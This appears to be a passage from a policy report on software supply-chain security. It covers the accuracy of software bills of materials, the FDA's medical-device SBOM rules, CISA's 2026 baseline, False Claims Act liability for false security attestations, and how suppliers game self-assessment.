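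Some agencies did the checking themselves. One participant had asked a supplier for its source code, tested it and generated a new SBOM during the build. This gives an agency much better evidence than a supplier's own SBOM, but it works only with suppliers willing to share their code, takes considerable staff time, and leaves the agency doing checks that attestation was meant to make unnecessary.

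Agencies that received SBOMs still had trouble using them. Officials said that the lists needed other data before anyone could act on them, and one called the quality of the data and tools frustrating. Lists for single components often left out those components' own dependencies and did not show how the parts of a larger system fitted together. One participant said that an SBOM helped staff identify just the components that needed changing, so they did not have to do a full code analysis for every new version. It is unclear from the account how many other officials used the lists.

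The meeting produced less evidence about the Common Form. Participants compared its promises about practices to a clean kitchen, in which a cook can still make dangerous food. One participant reported that some companies were making their projects open source to avoid attestation. This may have been legitimate, because the rules exempted software that anyone could obtain freely. It may have helped buyers by letting them inspect the code, but it left no executive responsible for a signed claim.

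The officials wanted to know what data had gone into public AI models and thought an SBOM for AI could help, but they did not agree on the minimum it should contain. They worried that AI companies would comply as incompletely as software companies had.

### A regulator that can refuse

For medical devices, by contrast, Congress made the SBOM a legal requirement. In December 2022 it added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. Since March 2023, a company seeking permission to sell a new "cyber device" has had to submit a plan for finding and fixing flaws after the device goes on sale, along with an SBOM covering the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software. A cyber device contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A networked insulin pump is one example.

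Until October 2023, the FDA generally intended to work with applicants whose submissions lacked the new material. After that, it could refuse to accept such submissions for review.

This power counters the argument that vendors used against the officials in July 2025. A software company that withheld an SBOM from an agency risked at most one sale, and often none, while a device maker that withholds one risks losing access to the whole American market. The FDA also asks before the product goes on sale, when the company most wants an answer, whereas many agencies were asking about programs they already depended on. Because the duty is in a statute, a new official cannot cancel it with a memorandum, as Vought did with the Common Form.

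The incentive makes it very likely that new submissions now include an SBOM, but the law's effect on security is much less certain. The FDA decides whether to accept a submission by checking that the required material is present, and reviewers judge its substance later. It is not established how many submissions the FDA has turned away for a missing SBOM, or how often its staff or hospitals have used the lists to find a vulnerable device. The law also does not cover devices already on the market unless the maker changes them enough to need a new submission, so hospitals will run older equipment without these lists for years.

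## How accurate are software bills of materials?

An SBOM can have every required field filled in and still list the wrong components. Researchers who tested SBOM generators found that the files were usually well formed, but the tools often disagreed about the contents. Where researchers could establish which components a project used, accuracy ranged from very good to almost zero, depending on the tool and the programming language. The evidence comes from open-source projects, not from the SBOMs that suppliers deliver to agencies.

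The studies measure three different properties. For example, the deepface entry lists version 2.5.3 of facenet-pytorch under the MIT licence. This entry is valid if it has the fields that the file format or the government requires, consistent if another tool run on the same code produces the same entry, and accurate if deepface uses that version and the package carries that licence. A valid entry can still be inaccurate, and so can a consistent one, because two tools can make the same mistake.

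Wang and colleagues, who published the deepface entry, measured all three. They ran six free tools, including GitHub's and Microsoft's, on 3,287 popular GitHub projects written mainly in C, C++, Java or Python. They did this in October 2024 and again with newer versions of the tools in October 2025, producing 55,444 SBOMs in total.

### Complete fields

Every tool filled in all the fields its file format required. Most of those fields describe the file itself, including its format version and the tool that created it. In the first US baseline, published in 2021, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) also asked for facts about each component, including its supplier. Microsoft's tool listed a supplier for 79 per cent of components on average. No other tool reached 40 per cent in any language, and GitHub's listed none. Wang and colleagues call this an "illusion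 of completeness", because a file can pass the format's check while lacking information that a government has asked for.

*Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in a larger sample, GitHub's SBOMs for 10,000 projects, with 1,000 in each of ten languages. None of the SBOMs met the 2021 baseline, because they all lacked supplier names.

The study also shows how a perfect score can mislead. Programs use some components directly and others indirectly, because a direct component needs them. In GitHub's SBOMs, every indirect component listed had a version number because the tool left out indirect components whenever it did not know the version of the component that required them. A buyer who checked only for blank fields would not have noticed that some indirect components were missing.

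### Agreement between tools

Wang and colleagues paired packages that had the same name and a sufficiently similar version and identifier, then divided the number of pairs by the length of the longer list. If one tool lists 10 packages for a project, another lists 12, and the lists have 2 in common, agreement is 2 out of 12, or about 17 per cent. Other researchers use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared packages by the number of different packages across both lists. The same lists contain 20 different packages (10 plus 12, minus the 2 counted twice), so they would score 10 per cent.

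The table gives the average agreement on packages. The last column compares each tool's 2025 results with its 2024 results.

| Language | Different tools, October 2024 | Different tools, October 2025 | Same tool, 2024 against 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ | 7.84% | 6.77% | 51.62% |
| Java | 12.77% | 8.70% | 52.61% |
| Python | 10.09% | 8.42% | 46.96% |

At 10 per cent agreement, two tools that each listed 100 packages for a project would have 10 in common. Agreement did not improve over the year. An agency that merely updated its SBOM tool could get a very different list for a product it had already recorded.

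These averages include some extreme pairs of tools. Syft and cdxgen agreed on 64 per cent of packages in Java projects, while ScanCode agreed with almost nothing. A check of 100 Python projects showed that this was because ScanCode's lists contained only the project itself or ScanCode. Excluding ScanCode raises the 2024 averages only to about 10 per cent for C and C++, 16 per cent for Java and 13 per cent for Python. Matching packages by name and ignoring versions and identifiers gives between 13 and 16 per cent.

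Two lists can have low agreement without conflicting. If one tool reports only 10 direct components and another reports those 10 plus 90 indirect ones, their agreement is 10 per cent, although every component on both lists may be correct.

Bhuiyan and colleagues found much higher agreement when they compared GitHub's tool with Microsoft's. The share of components that both tools listed ranged from 43 per cent in PHP projects to 77 per cent in Go projects. For Java it was 49 per cent, whereas Wang and colleagues had found about 3 per cent for the same two tools. Differences in method probably explain part of the gap. Bhuiyan's team ignored version numbers in these comparisons, and when it required versions to match as well, agreement for Go fell from 77 to 33 per cent. It also pooled all the projects in a language, so projects with long lists counted for more, whereas Wang's team gave every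 project equal weight. The two studies also used different projects and tool versions. The figures of 8 to 13 per cent are therefore good evidence that tools often disagree, but they are not a reliable estimate of how much any two tools will disagree.

### How often the contents are true

To measure accuracy, researchers need a correct list to compare against. Wang and colleagues made a list of 660 packages for 100 small Python projects. They read the developers' own lists of packages, searched the code for others, and looked up suppliers and licences in official sources. Two of them checked each entry independently.

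GitHub's tool did best, finding 58.5 per cent of the packages, though it produced a usable file for only 36 of the 100 projects. The tool cdxgen found 43 per cent and Syft 12 per cent. The tools did worse on licences, giving the right one for between zero and 18.49 per cent of the packages they identified correctly.

The licence result holds for those Python projects, but not for software in general. Bhuiyan and colleagues tested four tools on 200 projects in each of three languages, and the table shows their results for GitHub's and Microsoft's tools. The last two columns cover only the components that each tool identified correctly.

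| Language and tool | Real components found | Listed components that were real | Correct version | Correct licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, GitHub | 57.3% | 33.7% | 21.6% | 19.7% |
| Python, Microsoft | 66.4% | 44.4% | 69.8% | 27.6% |
| Java, GitHub | 38.2% | 46.8% | 53.7% | 28.5% |
| Java, Microsoft | 98.4% | 79.3% | 95.6% | 8.7% |
| JavaScript, GitHub | 86.7% | 88.2% | 90.4% | 94.7% |
| JavaScript, Microsoft | 80.3% | 87.9% | 88.8% | 78.5% |

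The JavaScript results are strong partly because the researchers chose only projects with a lockfile, which records the exact version of every installed package and which a tool can copy almost directly. The Java results show that a tool can be excellent on one field and poor on another, so a buyer cannot assume the licences are right just because the versions are.

The two studies also define a correct version differently. Developers often name a package without specifying a version, as they did for 74 per cent of the packages in Wang's list. In those cases, Wang's team counted a tool as correct only if it left the version blank. Bhuiyan's team installed each Python project's packages and checked the SBOM against the installed versions. Microsoft's tool got 11 per cent of Python versions right by Wang's standard and 70 per cent by Bhuiyan's. An agency searching for known flaws needs the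 installed version rather than what the developer wrote, so Bhuiyan's standard is closer to its purpose.

Version errors in an SBOM can create unnecessary work. Bhuiyan and colleagues looked up setuptools, a common Python package, in a public vulnerability database. Version 77.0.3 had two known flaws, but a search without a version returned six. An agency whose SBOM omitted the version would have to investigate four flaws that did not affect it. A missing component is more dangerous, because the search returns nothing and the agency may conclude that the software is safe.

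Suppliers' SBOMs could be more accurate than the ones these tools produced for public code. A supplier can generate the SBOM while building its product, when it has the exact files, and its staff can correct the result. It might also use a commercial tool that none of these researchers tested. But suppliers' SBOMs may also be less accurate, since some agencies have received incomplete lists from vendors. To find out, researchers would need a sample of the SBOMs that suppliers have delivered and enough access to the products to check them. Until then, an agency should ask each supplier which tool it used and how it checked the output.

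### Why tools disagree

Tool makers do not share a definition of a component. *Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann, Krane and colleagues, 2026) compares official definitions and finds that they conflict. On the paper's reading, the operating system's shared libraries count as components under Biden's 2021 order, but not under the definition NTIA used. Code that a program loads while running counts under Germany's technical guideline, but not under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to draw up SBOMs.

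The tools also differ in what they count as a component. Trivy, another free tool, lists lockfiles, and the others generally do not. Four of the five tools Reichmann's team tested listed the Rust language as a component of Rust projects, but Microsoft's did not. If a list omits Rust, a buyer cannot tell whether the product does not use it or the tool does not count it. Reichmann and colleagues propose counting any outside code that ships with a product or runs as part of it, because such code could introduce a vulnerability. This definition suits security, though a lawyer checking licences might need a different one.

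The tools also miss components that nearly everyone would include. Reichmann and colleagues wrote two small packages of their own and built them into test programs in six languages, using a different method each time. Because they had written the packages, they knew exactly what each SBOM should contain. They made 225 test runs with five tools, and the results depended on how the package got into the program:

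- Tools mostly found packages installed through a package manager, the program that developers use to download components and record them. Syft and Trivy still missed Python packages that had no exact version.
- No tool found a package whose source file the researchers had simply copied into the project.
- When the researchers added a package during the build, only cdxgen and Syft found it, and only in Java.
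- No tool reported that a program was using libc, a basic library written in C that most Linux programs depend on.

Most of the tools could not find copied code because they read the package manager's records instead of the program's own code. Some have optional settings that search more deeply, but these may run the project's code, which is risky if the code is malicious. Reichmann's team used the default settings, so a careful user might get better results, but the team also supplied lockfiles wherever possible, and results might be worse for real projects, which often lack them.

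Developers cause some of the errors. Bhuiyan and colleagues examined 9,575 Python components that had no version in GitHub's SBOMs. In 62 per cent of cases, the developer had listed the package without a version in the project's main requirements file. A tool cannot copy a missing version from that file, but it can sometimes determine the version by installing the package.

Tools can also disagree on what to call a component. In one Java test, they gave the researchers' package three different names. People can see that the names refer to the same package, but a simple automatic comparison would treat them as three components.

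An SBOM can be valid even if it lists no components. When the tool ORT could not find a file it needed, it stopped with an error and produced no SBOM. When in doubt, the other tools generated an SBOM without components. A developer justified this in a comment in cdxgen's code, "Some SBOM is better than no SBOM." That makes sense for a partial list that warns of its gaps, and cdxgen does warn users when a lockfile is missing. But an empty list without a warning is worse than none, because an inattentive buyer may think the product has no outside components.

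### Rebuilding the list

Rebuilding an SBOM from the supplier's source code avoids some of these problems. One official at the July 2025 meeting had done this. According to Hamer and colleagues, the official's team signed the code it had built, using an add-on to its programming software, and the official considered the resulting SBOM as trustworthy as an SBOM could be. Other participants thought tools were close to producing good SBOMs, but only if users put in work, and noted that tools still gave different lists for the same software.

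An agency that rebuilds the software doesn't have to trust the supplier's list, but its own tool may still miss copied code or libraries that load later. The new SBOM also describes the agency's build, which may differ from the supplier's if the two used different settings or package versions. The agency would have to compare the two builds, or install its own, to be sure that the list applied to the software it was running.

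### What CISA changed in 2026

CISA's July 2026 baseline has 17 required fields, up from seven. Seven of the ten new fields describe the SBOM itself: its author's digital signature, its version number, the name and version of its format, the name and version of the tool that made it, and whether the author generated it before, during or after the build. The other three give each component's licence, its hash and the method used to compute the hash. The August 2025 draft (CISA, 2025) had added only the hash, the licence, the tool's name and the stage of generation. Smith reports that CISA received more than 90 public comments on the draft.

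CISA also wants the list to cover all components, including indirect ones, whereas NTIA asked only for top-level components in 2021. CISA has replaced the supplier's name with the producer's because users were unsure whether "supplier" meant the maker or the distributor. It also wants authors to correct errors promptly. In 2021, NTIA asked users to tolerate mistakes.

Some of these changes should help buyers judge a list. If an SBOM names the tool that made it and the tool's version, an agency can tell whether a list changed because the supplier updated the product or the tool. If the SBOM also gives the stage at which it was generated, the agency can avoid treating a list made from source code as a record of the finished program. The signature helps less, because a supplier can sign an inaccurate list. CISA has also added licences, which the tools often got wrong, without providing a way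 to test them.

CISA leaves confirming the "accuracy, coverage, and completeness" of an SBOM outside the baseline, as TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* also emphasises. It suggests that organisations wanting this confirmation compare the list with public code repositories or use tools that analyse the finished program. This is reasonable advice, but an agency without the staff or tools to follow it has to trust the supplier.

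Elsewhere in the same document, CISA is more confident than the evidence supports. It says it dropped the tolerance for mistakes because data quality has improved so much that recipients "can expect SBOM data to be accurate". It gives no figures for this, and only nine months earlier Wang and colleagues had found no improvement in agreement between tools. CISA may have had in mind suppliers that generate lists during their own builds, which these researchers did not test.

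CISA also says that if a component is not on the list, a recipient should be able to conclude that a newly reported flaw in that component does not affect them. This is a good standard for suppliers, but it is dangerous for buyers to assume that suppliers already meet it. In Bhuiyan's Python tests, GitHub's tool missed 43 per cent of the real components, so an agency relying on such a list would wrongly rule out many flaws.

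The baseline creates no legal duty, and CISA advises organisations to cover matters such as completeness, corrections and withheld information in their contracts. An agency that wants an accurate SBOM will therefore have to write its own test into the contract, for example by requiring the supplier to explain any component that the agency's scan finds but the list omits. The baseline also applies to AI software, but CISA added no fields specific to AI, and an AI inventory can be incomplete in additional ways.

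## What happens to a supplier whose security claims are false?

A supplier that misleads the US government about its security can owe three times what the government lost, and the executive who signed the statement can go to prison. Usually, though, the supplier pays a settlement, often years later and without admitting liability, typically because an insider sued. No public case appears to have relied on the Common Form.

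### How the False Claims Act works

Congress passed the False Claims Act during the Civil War to deal with fraudulent contractors. To win a case, the government must show that a supplier made a false claim for payment, that it did so knowingly, and that the falsehood mattered to the decision to pay. Because this is a civil law, the government needs to show only that each of these is more likely true than not.

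A claim for payment is usually an invoice. Some invoices are false because the supplier never delivered the goods, but in security cases the supplier generally delivered something that worked and misled the government about a security requirement of the contract. It may have lied to win the contract, signed a false statement later, or sent invoices without disclosing that it was ignoring one of the terms.

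The Act's definition of knowledge includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a chief executive cannot escape liability by refusing to read the security team's reports. Honest mistakes do not count, so a SolarWinds executive who sincerely believed in 2020 that the company built Orion securely would probably not have been liable. Courts have also resisted adding together what different employees knew. In a 2010 case against the contractor Science Applications International Corporation, a federal appeals court rejected the idea that a company acts knowingly whenever its innocent employees hold pieces of information that together would reveal the falsehood. This helps large companies whose engineers and executives rarely talk to each other.

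The third element is materiality, meaning that the false statement could have influenced the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court explained the test in *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). Yarushka Rivera, a teenager covered by the public health insurance programme Medicaid, died of a seizure after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic where many of the staff lacked the required licences or supervision. Her parents sued the clinic's owner. The clinic did not expressly claim in its bills that its staff met the rules, but it used billing codes for particular services and types of staff. The Court held unanimously that such bills can be false because leaving out a serious violation makes them misleading.

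The Court also called the materiality standard "demanding". How the government has responded to violations is better evidence of materiality than how it labels a requirement. Labelling a requirement a condition of payment is not enough to make it material, and neither is the government's option to refuse payment. If an agency consistently refuses to pay suppliers that break a rule, the rule is probably material. If it knows about a violation and pays in full anyway, that is very strong evidence that the rule is not material.

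A supplier that loses a False Claims Act case owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The Justice Department set that penalty at between $14,308 and $28,619 in 2025, and every invoice can count as a separate claim. Damages can drop to as little as double the loss if the company promptly reports itself and cooperates.

The Act also "deputizes" private citizens to bring these cases, as Willett (2026) put it in a federal appeals court opinion, *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*. The whistleblower files the suit in secret and serves it only on the government, which has at least 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take over. If it declines, the whistleblower may continue alone. A successful whistleblower generally receives 15 to 25 per cent of the money recovered if the government joins the case, and 25 to 30 per cent if it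 does not.

### A worked example

Suppose a company sells an agency a staff scheduling program for $40,000 a month over two years and sends 24 invoices totaling $960,000. Before the sale, its chief executive signs the Common Form, which includes a promise to separate and protect the environments where the company builds software. The head of engineering has already warned the chief executive in writing that developers build the program on the same computers they use for email.

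If a court finds the invoices false, the penalties alone would total between $343,392 and $686,856. The damages are harder to calculate because the program worked and nobody attacked it. The table shows three ways a court might value the agency's loss.

| The agency's loss | Three times the loss | Total with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the program did its job | $0 | $343,392 to $686,856 |
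| $240,000, because less secure software was worth a quarter less | $720,000 | $1,063,392 to $1,406,856 |
| $960,000, because the software was worthless to the agency | $2,880,000 | $3,223,392 to $3,566,856 |

Most cases settle before a court decides any of this, often for about double the estimated loss. On the middle estimate, the company would pay around $480,000. If the head of engineering had brought the case and the government had joined it, the engineer would receive between $72,000 and $120,000 of that.

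### The criminal law on the form

The Common Form includes a warning about section 1001 of the federal criminal code, which makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to the government. An individual normally faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The law applies even if the government never pays anything, and the signer can be prosecuted personally, whereas the company usually pays a False Claims Act settlement.

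Prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the signer knew the statement was false. The form's phrase "to the best of my knowledge" makes this harder. The chief executive in the example would risk conviction because of the written warning. Without it, prosecutors would have little evidence that the executive knew. No prosecution over a Common Form appears to be public.

### Who has paid

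In October 2021 the Justice Department announced a Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative to use the False Claims Act against contractors that knowingly misrepresent their security. The table covers two earlier whistleblower suits, one settled before the initiative and one after, along with a 2025 case about software and four settlements from 2026.

| Supplier | Payment | Who raised the alarm | Whistleblower's share |
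|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, 2019 | $8.6 million | Employee of a distribution partner | 20% |
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, 2022 | $9 million | Former employee | 29% |
| Illumina, 2025 | $9.8 million | Former director | 19% |
| LOGZONE, June 2026 | $507,144 | Government assessors | None announced |
| Honeywell Aerospace, September 2026 | $2,042,518 | Former employee | 18% |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, November 2026 | $13 million | Former director of cybersecurity | 18% |
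| Johnson Controls, November 2026 | $5 million | Former security governance manager | 17% |

Cisco made the first payout in a False Claims Act case over a failure to meet cybersecurity standards, according to Reuters (2019). James Glenn, who worked in Europe for a Cisco distributor, sent Cisco detailed reports of critical flaws in its video surveillance software in 2008, according to his lawyers at Constantine Cannon (2019). He sued in 2011, and the case stayed secret until it settled in 2019. Cisco paid $2.6 million to the federal government and about $6 million to states and the District of Columbia, according to Dinsmore's *First False Claims Act Settlement Over Flawed Cybersecurity Could Be a Harbinger*.

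Brian Markus accused Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket and missile engines, of misrepresenting how far it met the security requirements in its contracts, and took the case to trial himself. The company settled on the second day, according to the Justice Department's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million*. The case produced one of the few court rulings on materiality in this field. Aerojet argued that the government had paid even after being told that the company did not fully comply. In 2019 the trial judge, William Shubb, refused to dismiss the case on this ground. He reasoned that even if the government never expected full compliance, the extent of the shortfall could still have affected its decision. Disclosing some noncompliance therefore does not necessarily protect a supplier that understates the problem.

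Illumina's case is the closest to software attestation. Between 2016 and 2023, the company allegedly sold government agencies DNA-reading machines whose software had security flaws. The Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* describes allegations that Illumina neglected security when it designed, developed and monitored the software, and falsely represented that the software met standards from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization. The customers included the Justice Department, according to Hogan Lovells. The announcement does not mention any break-in. The government's complaint was that it had paid for a level of security it did not receive, which would also be true if a supplier submitted a false Common Form.

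The 2026 cases concern contractors' own networks, and most of the allegations are about missing paperwork and basic controls. *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026) reports that ILC, which holds contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA, allegedly stored sensitive data with an outside cloud company without proper safeguards and lacked up-to-date security plans. Policy Authority's *Cyber Settlements Put Audit Trails Under Scrutiny* reports that Johnson Controls allegedly had an inadequate security plan and failed to properly document or carry out a plan of action to fix its deficiencies. The Johnson Controls case suggests that a software supplier could also have been liable if it submitted a plan of action instead of signing the Common Form and then neglected the plan.

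Honeywell's settlement covered a single network that, from April 2020 to December 2023, allegedly fell short of NIST's security requirements for contractors, according to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026). LOGZONE, a small Alabama company, is the exception in the table because the government found the problem itself. Defence Department assessors scored its compliance with the same requirements at -170, on a scale from -203 to 110, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*.

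Liability can also reach companies that did not make the original claim. Ingersoll Rand bought ILC Dover in June 2024, near the end of the period in question, and says it had fixed the problems by that October. HSToday's *Defense Contractors to Pay $8.4M* reported that Raytheon and Nightwing Group jointly agreed in 2025 to pay $8.4 million over a Raytheon division's network. Nightwing was involved because it had bought that business, which made it the "successor in liability" (quoted in Mayer Brown, 2026).

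A company further down the supply chain can be liable even if it never bills the government. Swiss Automation, which machined parts for larger defence contractors, paid $421,234 over allegations that it caused false claims, according to the Justice Department's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*. OMB never asked makers of software components to sign the Common Form. Similarly, though, a component maker that lied to the company selling the finished product could, in principle, still be sued.

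### Why no case has used the Common Form

Timing is one reason, since agencies began collecting the form only in 2024. The ILC and Johnson Controls cases took roughly two years to settle. Policy Authority considers that quick and notes that such lawsuits often take five to ten years. A whistleblower generally has six years from a false claim to sue, so cases over 2024 invoices could begin as late as 2030. Some may already have been filed under seal.

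A case based on the form would also be hard to win, because several of its promises are loosely worded. For example, a supplier promises to keep provenance data only "to the greatest extent feasible". Jason Weiss of the software company TestifySec therefore went too far when he wrote in Federal News Network in 2024 that a supplier that signed the form and then claimed it could not provide this data had "likely run afoul" of the Act. A supplier's admission that it had no such records at all would still be useful evidence.

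The Supreme Court has made vague wording a weaker defence. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), a case about drug prices reported by pharmacies, it held that knowledge depends on what the defendant believed when it submitted the claim. If internal emails show that a supplier's managers believed they were making no "good-faith effort", the supplier cannot rely on a reasonable interpretation of that phrase that its lawyers thought of afterwards. Without such evidence, the vague wording still helps the supplier.

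The most interesting dispute would be over materiality. The government could point out that OMB told agencies to obtain the form before using new software, and that the Commerce Department was prepared to cancel a purchase if a supplier refused to provide it. The supplier could reply that agencies collected forms inconsistently, accepted them without questioning the contents, and could keep using software from suppliers that admitted to gaps. It would also quote Vought's reasons for withdrawing the requirement. The withdrawal came after the 2024 and 2025 invoices, so it should count for less than what agencies did at the time. But under *Escobar*, the form is harder to enforce if the agency never turns a supplier away.

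A supplier can still be liable to the government for a false statement about security, as Illumina was, even if it didn't make the statement on a standard form. Now that agencies write their own requirements, a supplier's legal risk depends mostly on its contracts and on what it says to win them.

### The SolarWinds security statement

In late 2017, SolarWinds published a "Security Statement" on its website telling customers that the company followed NIST's cybersecurity framework, developed software under a secure process, enforced strong passwords and limited employees' access to what their jobs required.

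The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. Unlike in a False Claims Act case, the SEC argued that SolarWinds had deceived the people who bought its shares, whether or not any agency had relied on the statement. According to the SEC, many employees had administrator rights they did not need, the company did not enforce its password rules, and internal messages showed that Brown and others knew.

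Judge Paul Engelmayer ruled on SolarWinds's request to dismiss the case on 18 July 2024. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts alleged are true. He let the fraud claims over the Security Statement proceed against both the company and Brown, and concluded that the SEC had plausibly alleged misrepresentations about access controls, many of them "flat falsehoods". He dismissed the rest:

- He found that the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts praising its own security were too general for an investor to rely on.
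- He found the warnings about cyber risk in its official filings adequate, along with its first announcement of the attack.
- He rejected the SEC's argument that poor cybersecurity broke a law on internal accounting controls, because that law concerns financial accounting.

The claims that survived were about specific statements. A company risks little by boasting of its commitment to security, but if it describes its password rules, it can be caught breaking them. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to make its statements vaguer, although buyers need specific ones.

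The SEC dropped the case on 20 November 2025, before trial, so no court decided whether the statement was actually false. SolarWinds and Brown paid the SEC nothing, and the dismissal prevents it from bringing the same claims again. The SEC said that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. SolarWinds had already agreed in 2022 to pay $26 million, twice what ILC paid, to settle a shareholder suit that also relied partly on the Security Statement.

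### Can whistleblowers keep suing?

Whistleblowers started six of the seven cases in the table, so the Act would be much weaker without them. In September 2024 Kathryn Mizelle, a federal judge in Florida, ruled that whistleblower suits under the Act were unconstitutional in *Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates*, a case about health insurance payments. She reasoned that someone who sues on behalf of the United States exercises the power of a federal officer, and the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires officers to be properly appointed.

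The federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama overturned that ruling on 1 September 2026, as Littler's *Don’t Close the Compliance Manual Yet* (2026) reports. Whistleblowers can therefore still sue, but the court declined to rule on other constitutional objections. Law360's *11th Circ. FCA Qui Tam Revival Queues Up Next Challenges* expected a petition to the Supreme Court, though none appears to have been reported by early December. Law360's *11th Circ. Ruling Won't Prevent Qui Tam Constitutional Tests* suggested that the decision might do little to stop a "growing wave" of challenges.

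The government can also end a whistleblower's case. On 13 November 2026, Willett and two other judges upheld the dismissal of Brook Jackson's suit over Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials. The government had at first declined to take part, but later intervened to have the suit dismissed. It argued that the claims lacked merit, conflicted with federal health policy and would be expensive to litigate. The administration has called the attestation process burdensome and could make similar arguments against a suit over the Common Form, though it has continued to pursue contractors over other security requirements.

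### Does the threat keep suppliers honest?

If the allegations are true, the threat of a lawsuit failed to deter these companies for years. ILC's alleged violations lasted from 2018 to 2024, and Illumina's lasted more than seven years. These cases don't show how often the threat worked, because a company that fixed its security out of fear of a lawsuit would not appear in a Justice Department announcement.

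The sums are modest for large companies. Illumina's payment was about a fifth of one per cent of its annual revenue of roughly $4.4 billion. Suppose that separating the build computers in the worked example would have cost $300,000. A company that cared only about money and expected to settle for $480,000 would do the work only if it thought the chance of getting caught was above 60 per cent. Legal fees and embarrassment would lower that threshold, but the real chance of getting caught is probably much lower still.

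Detection is the weakest point. The government rarely finds these problems itself, though it did with LOGZONE, and few companies confess. Aero Turbine, a Californian defence contractor, did, and received credit for cooperating when it paid $1.75 million in 2025, according to the Justice Department's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*. Otherwise the government needs an insider who knows both what the company does and what it has told the government. With the Common Form, different people often knew these two things. An engineer might know that the company kept no provenance records but never see the form, because CISA's repository was closed to the public. If CISA had published the forms, any employee of a supplier could have compared the company's form with what happened at work.

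Settlements also leave the rules unclear, because courts seldom get to decide which security statements were false or what the falsehood cost. A supplier reading the Common Form in 2024 could not look up a judgment on how much effort counts as a "good-faith effort". Companies that settle generally deny liability or admit nothing, although MORSECORP made admissions when it paid $4.6 million in 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

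Despite all this, suppliers do seem to have feared liability. James Lewis told Cybersecurity Dive that this fear was the real burden. The form's softened wording supports his view, as do reports that companies chose open source over signing. Evidence that the fear improved anyone's security is harder to find.

Both views can be right. A small chance of a large, unpredictable penalty can worry a company's lawyers without changing what its engineers do. Lawyers can quickly and cheaply ask for softer wording, whereas rebuilding a development process takes months. Clear promises and regular checks would make the penalty more predictable, so honest suppliers should worry less and dishonest ones more.

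Fear of liability can also make suppliers share less. According to Hamer and colleagues, participants at the July 2025 meeting of federal officials discussed why so few companies publish statements on whether known flaws affect their products. They said that sharing such information can expose a company to legal claims, and gave the SEC's case against SolarWinds as an example. That case is an odd example, because the claims that survived concerned a statement that overstated the company's security. Still, if companies believe that candour is dangerous, buyers will learn less about the flaws in what they buy.

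## How do suppliers game self-assessment, and does outside certification stop them?

Suppliers game self-assessment mainly by choosing what to assess and when. They leave out computers that would lower their score, score a system that nobody uses, or keep an old score after learning that it is wrong. An outside assessor can catch much of this. But the assessed company usually chooses and pays the assessor, and in an experiment in India, auditors hired that way routinely passed factories that were breaking the law. The US Defense Department spent about seven years preparing to make outside assessment compulsory for many contractors. It suspended the plan in July 2026, four months before it was due to take effect.

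### Fraud, error and the lawful minimum

A supplier that makes a false attestation commits fraud if it knows the attestation is false or deliberately avoids finding out. It makes an honest error if it did reasonable work and still got the answer wrong, for example because its scanning tool missed code that a developer copied into the product. A supplier can also mislead legally with a true but nearly empty statement, as the Common Form's loose promise on provenance allowed.

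The buyer sees the same signed document in each case, but the remedies differ. Penalties deter fraud, and better tools and training reduce errors. None of these helps with a supplier that already complies with a weak requirement.

### Ways to look compliant

Security requirements often apply only to the systems that handle the buyer's information, and the supplier decides which systems those are. Narrowing this scope can be good practice, because a firm that keeps government data on one small, well-protected network has less to defend. It becomes gaming when the data also sits on computers outside that scope. The Justice Department's *United States Files Suit Against the Georgia Institute of Technology* alleges that when a laboratory there finally adopted a security plan, the plan left out some of the laptops, desktops and servers it should have covered.

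A supplier can also score a system other than the one it uses. Georgia Tech allegedly did this too, and the full case is below. An AI developer would do something similar by publishing test results for one version of a model and selling another.

A supplier can usually attest to a sound process and lawfully sell a flawed product, because the Common Form asked about practices. Biden complained about this in 2025 but named no company, and no public case links a specific signed form to a specific flawed product.

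Partial SBOMs are hard to classify as gaming. The vendors who sent federal officials incomplete SBOMs were mostly within their rights, since no general rule required a full one. An SBOM can also be incomplete because a tool failed. A buyer who receives a list of 40 components instead of 90 cannot tell whether the supplier withheld the rest or a tool missed them, unless the supplier marks what it withheld.

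Plans of action let a supplier keep selling while it fixes its gaps, but a supplier can game them by repeatedly postponing the finish date. In defence contracts, the contractor set that date itself. The government's Georgia Tech complaint, quoted by Holland & Knight (2024), says contractors must make "a genuine effort" to carry out these plans. That requirement is hard to enforce against a company that does a little each year, although the Johnson Controls settlement did cover an allegedly neglected plan.

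Finally, a supplier can leave an attestation on file after learning that it is wrong, even if it was accurate, or at least sincere, when signed.

### How the defence department scores its contractors

Defence contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information must follow 110 requirements for protecting it, set out in the NIST publication SP 800-171. The requirements cover areas such as passwords, antivirus software and incident reporting. Since December 2020, a contractor has needed a recent compliance score on file with the US Department of Defense for each relevant computer system before it can win a contract involving this information.

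A perfect score is 110. A contractor loses five, three or one points for each requirement it has not met, depending on how much harm the gap could do. A contractor that met none would score -203. The eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* allows partial credit only in limited cases, such as multi-factor authentication.

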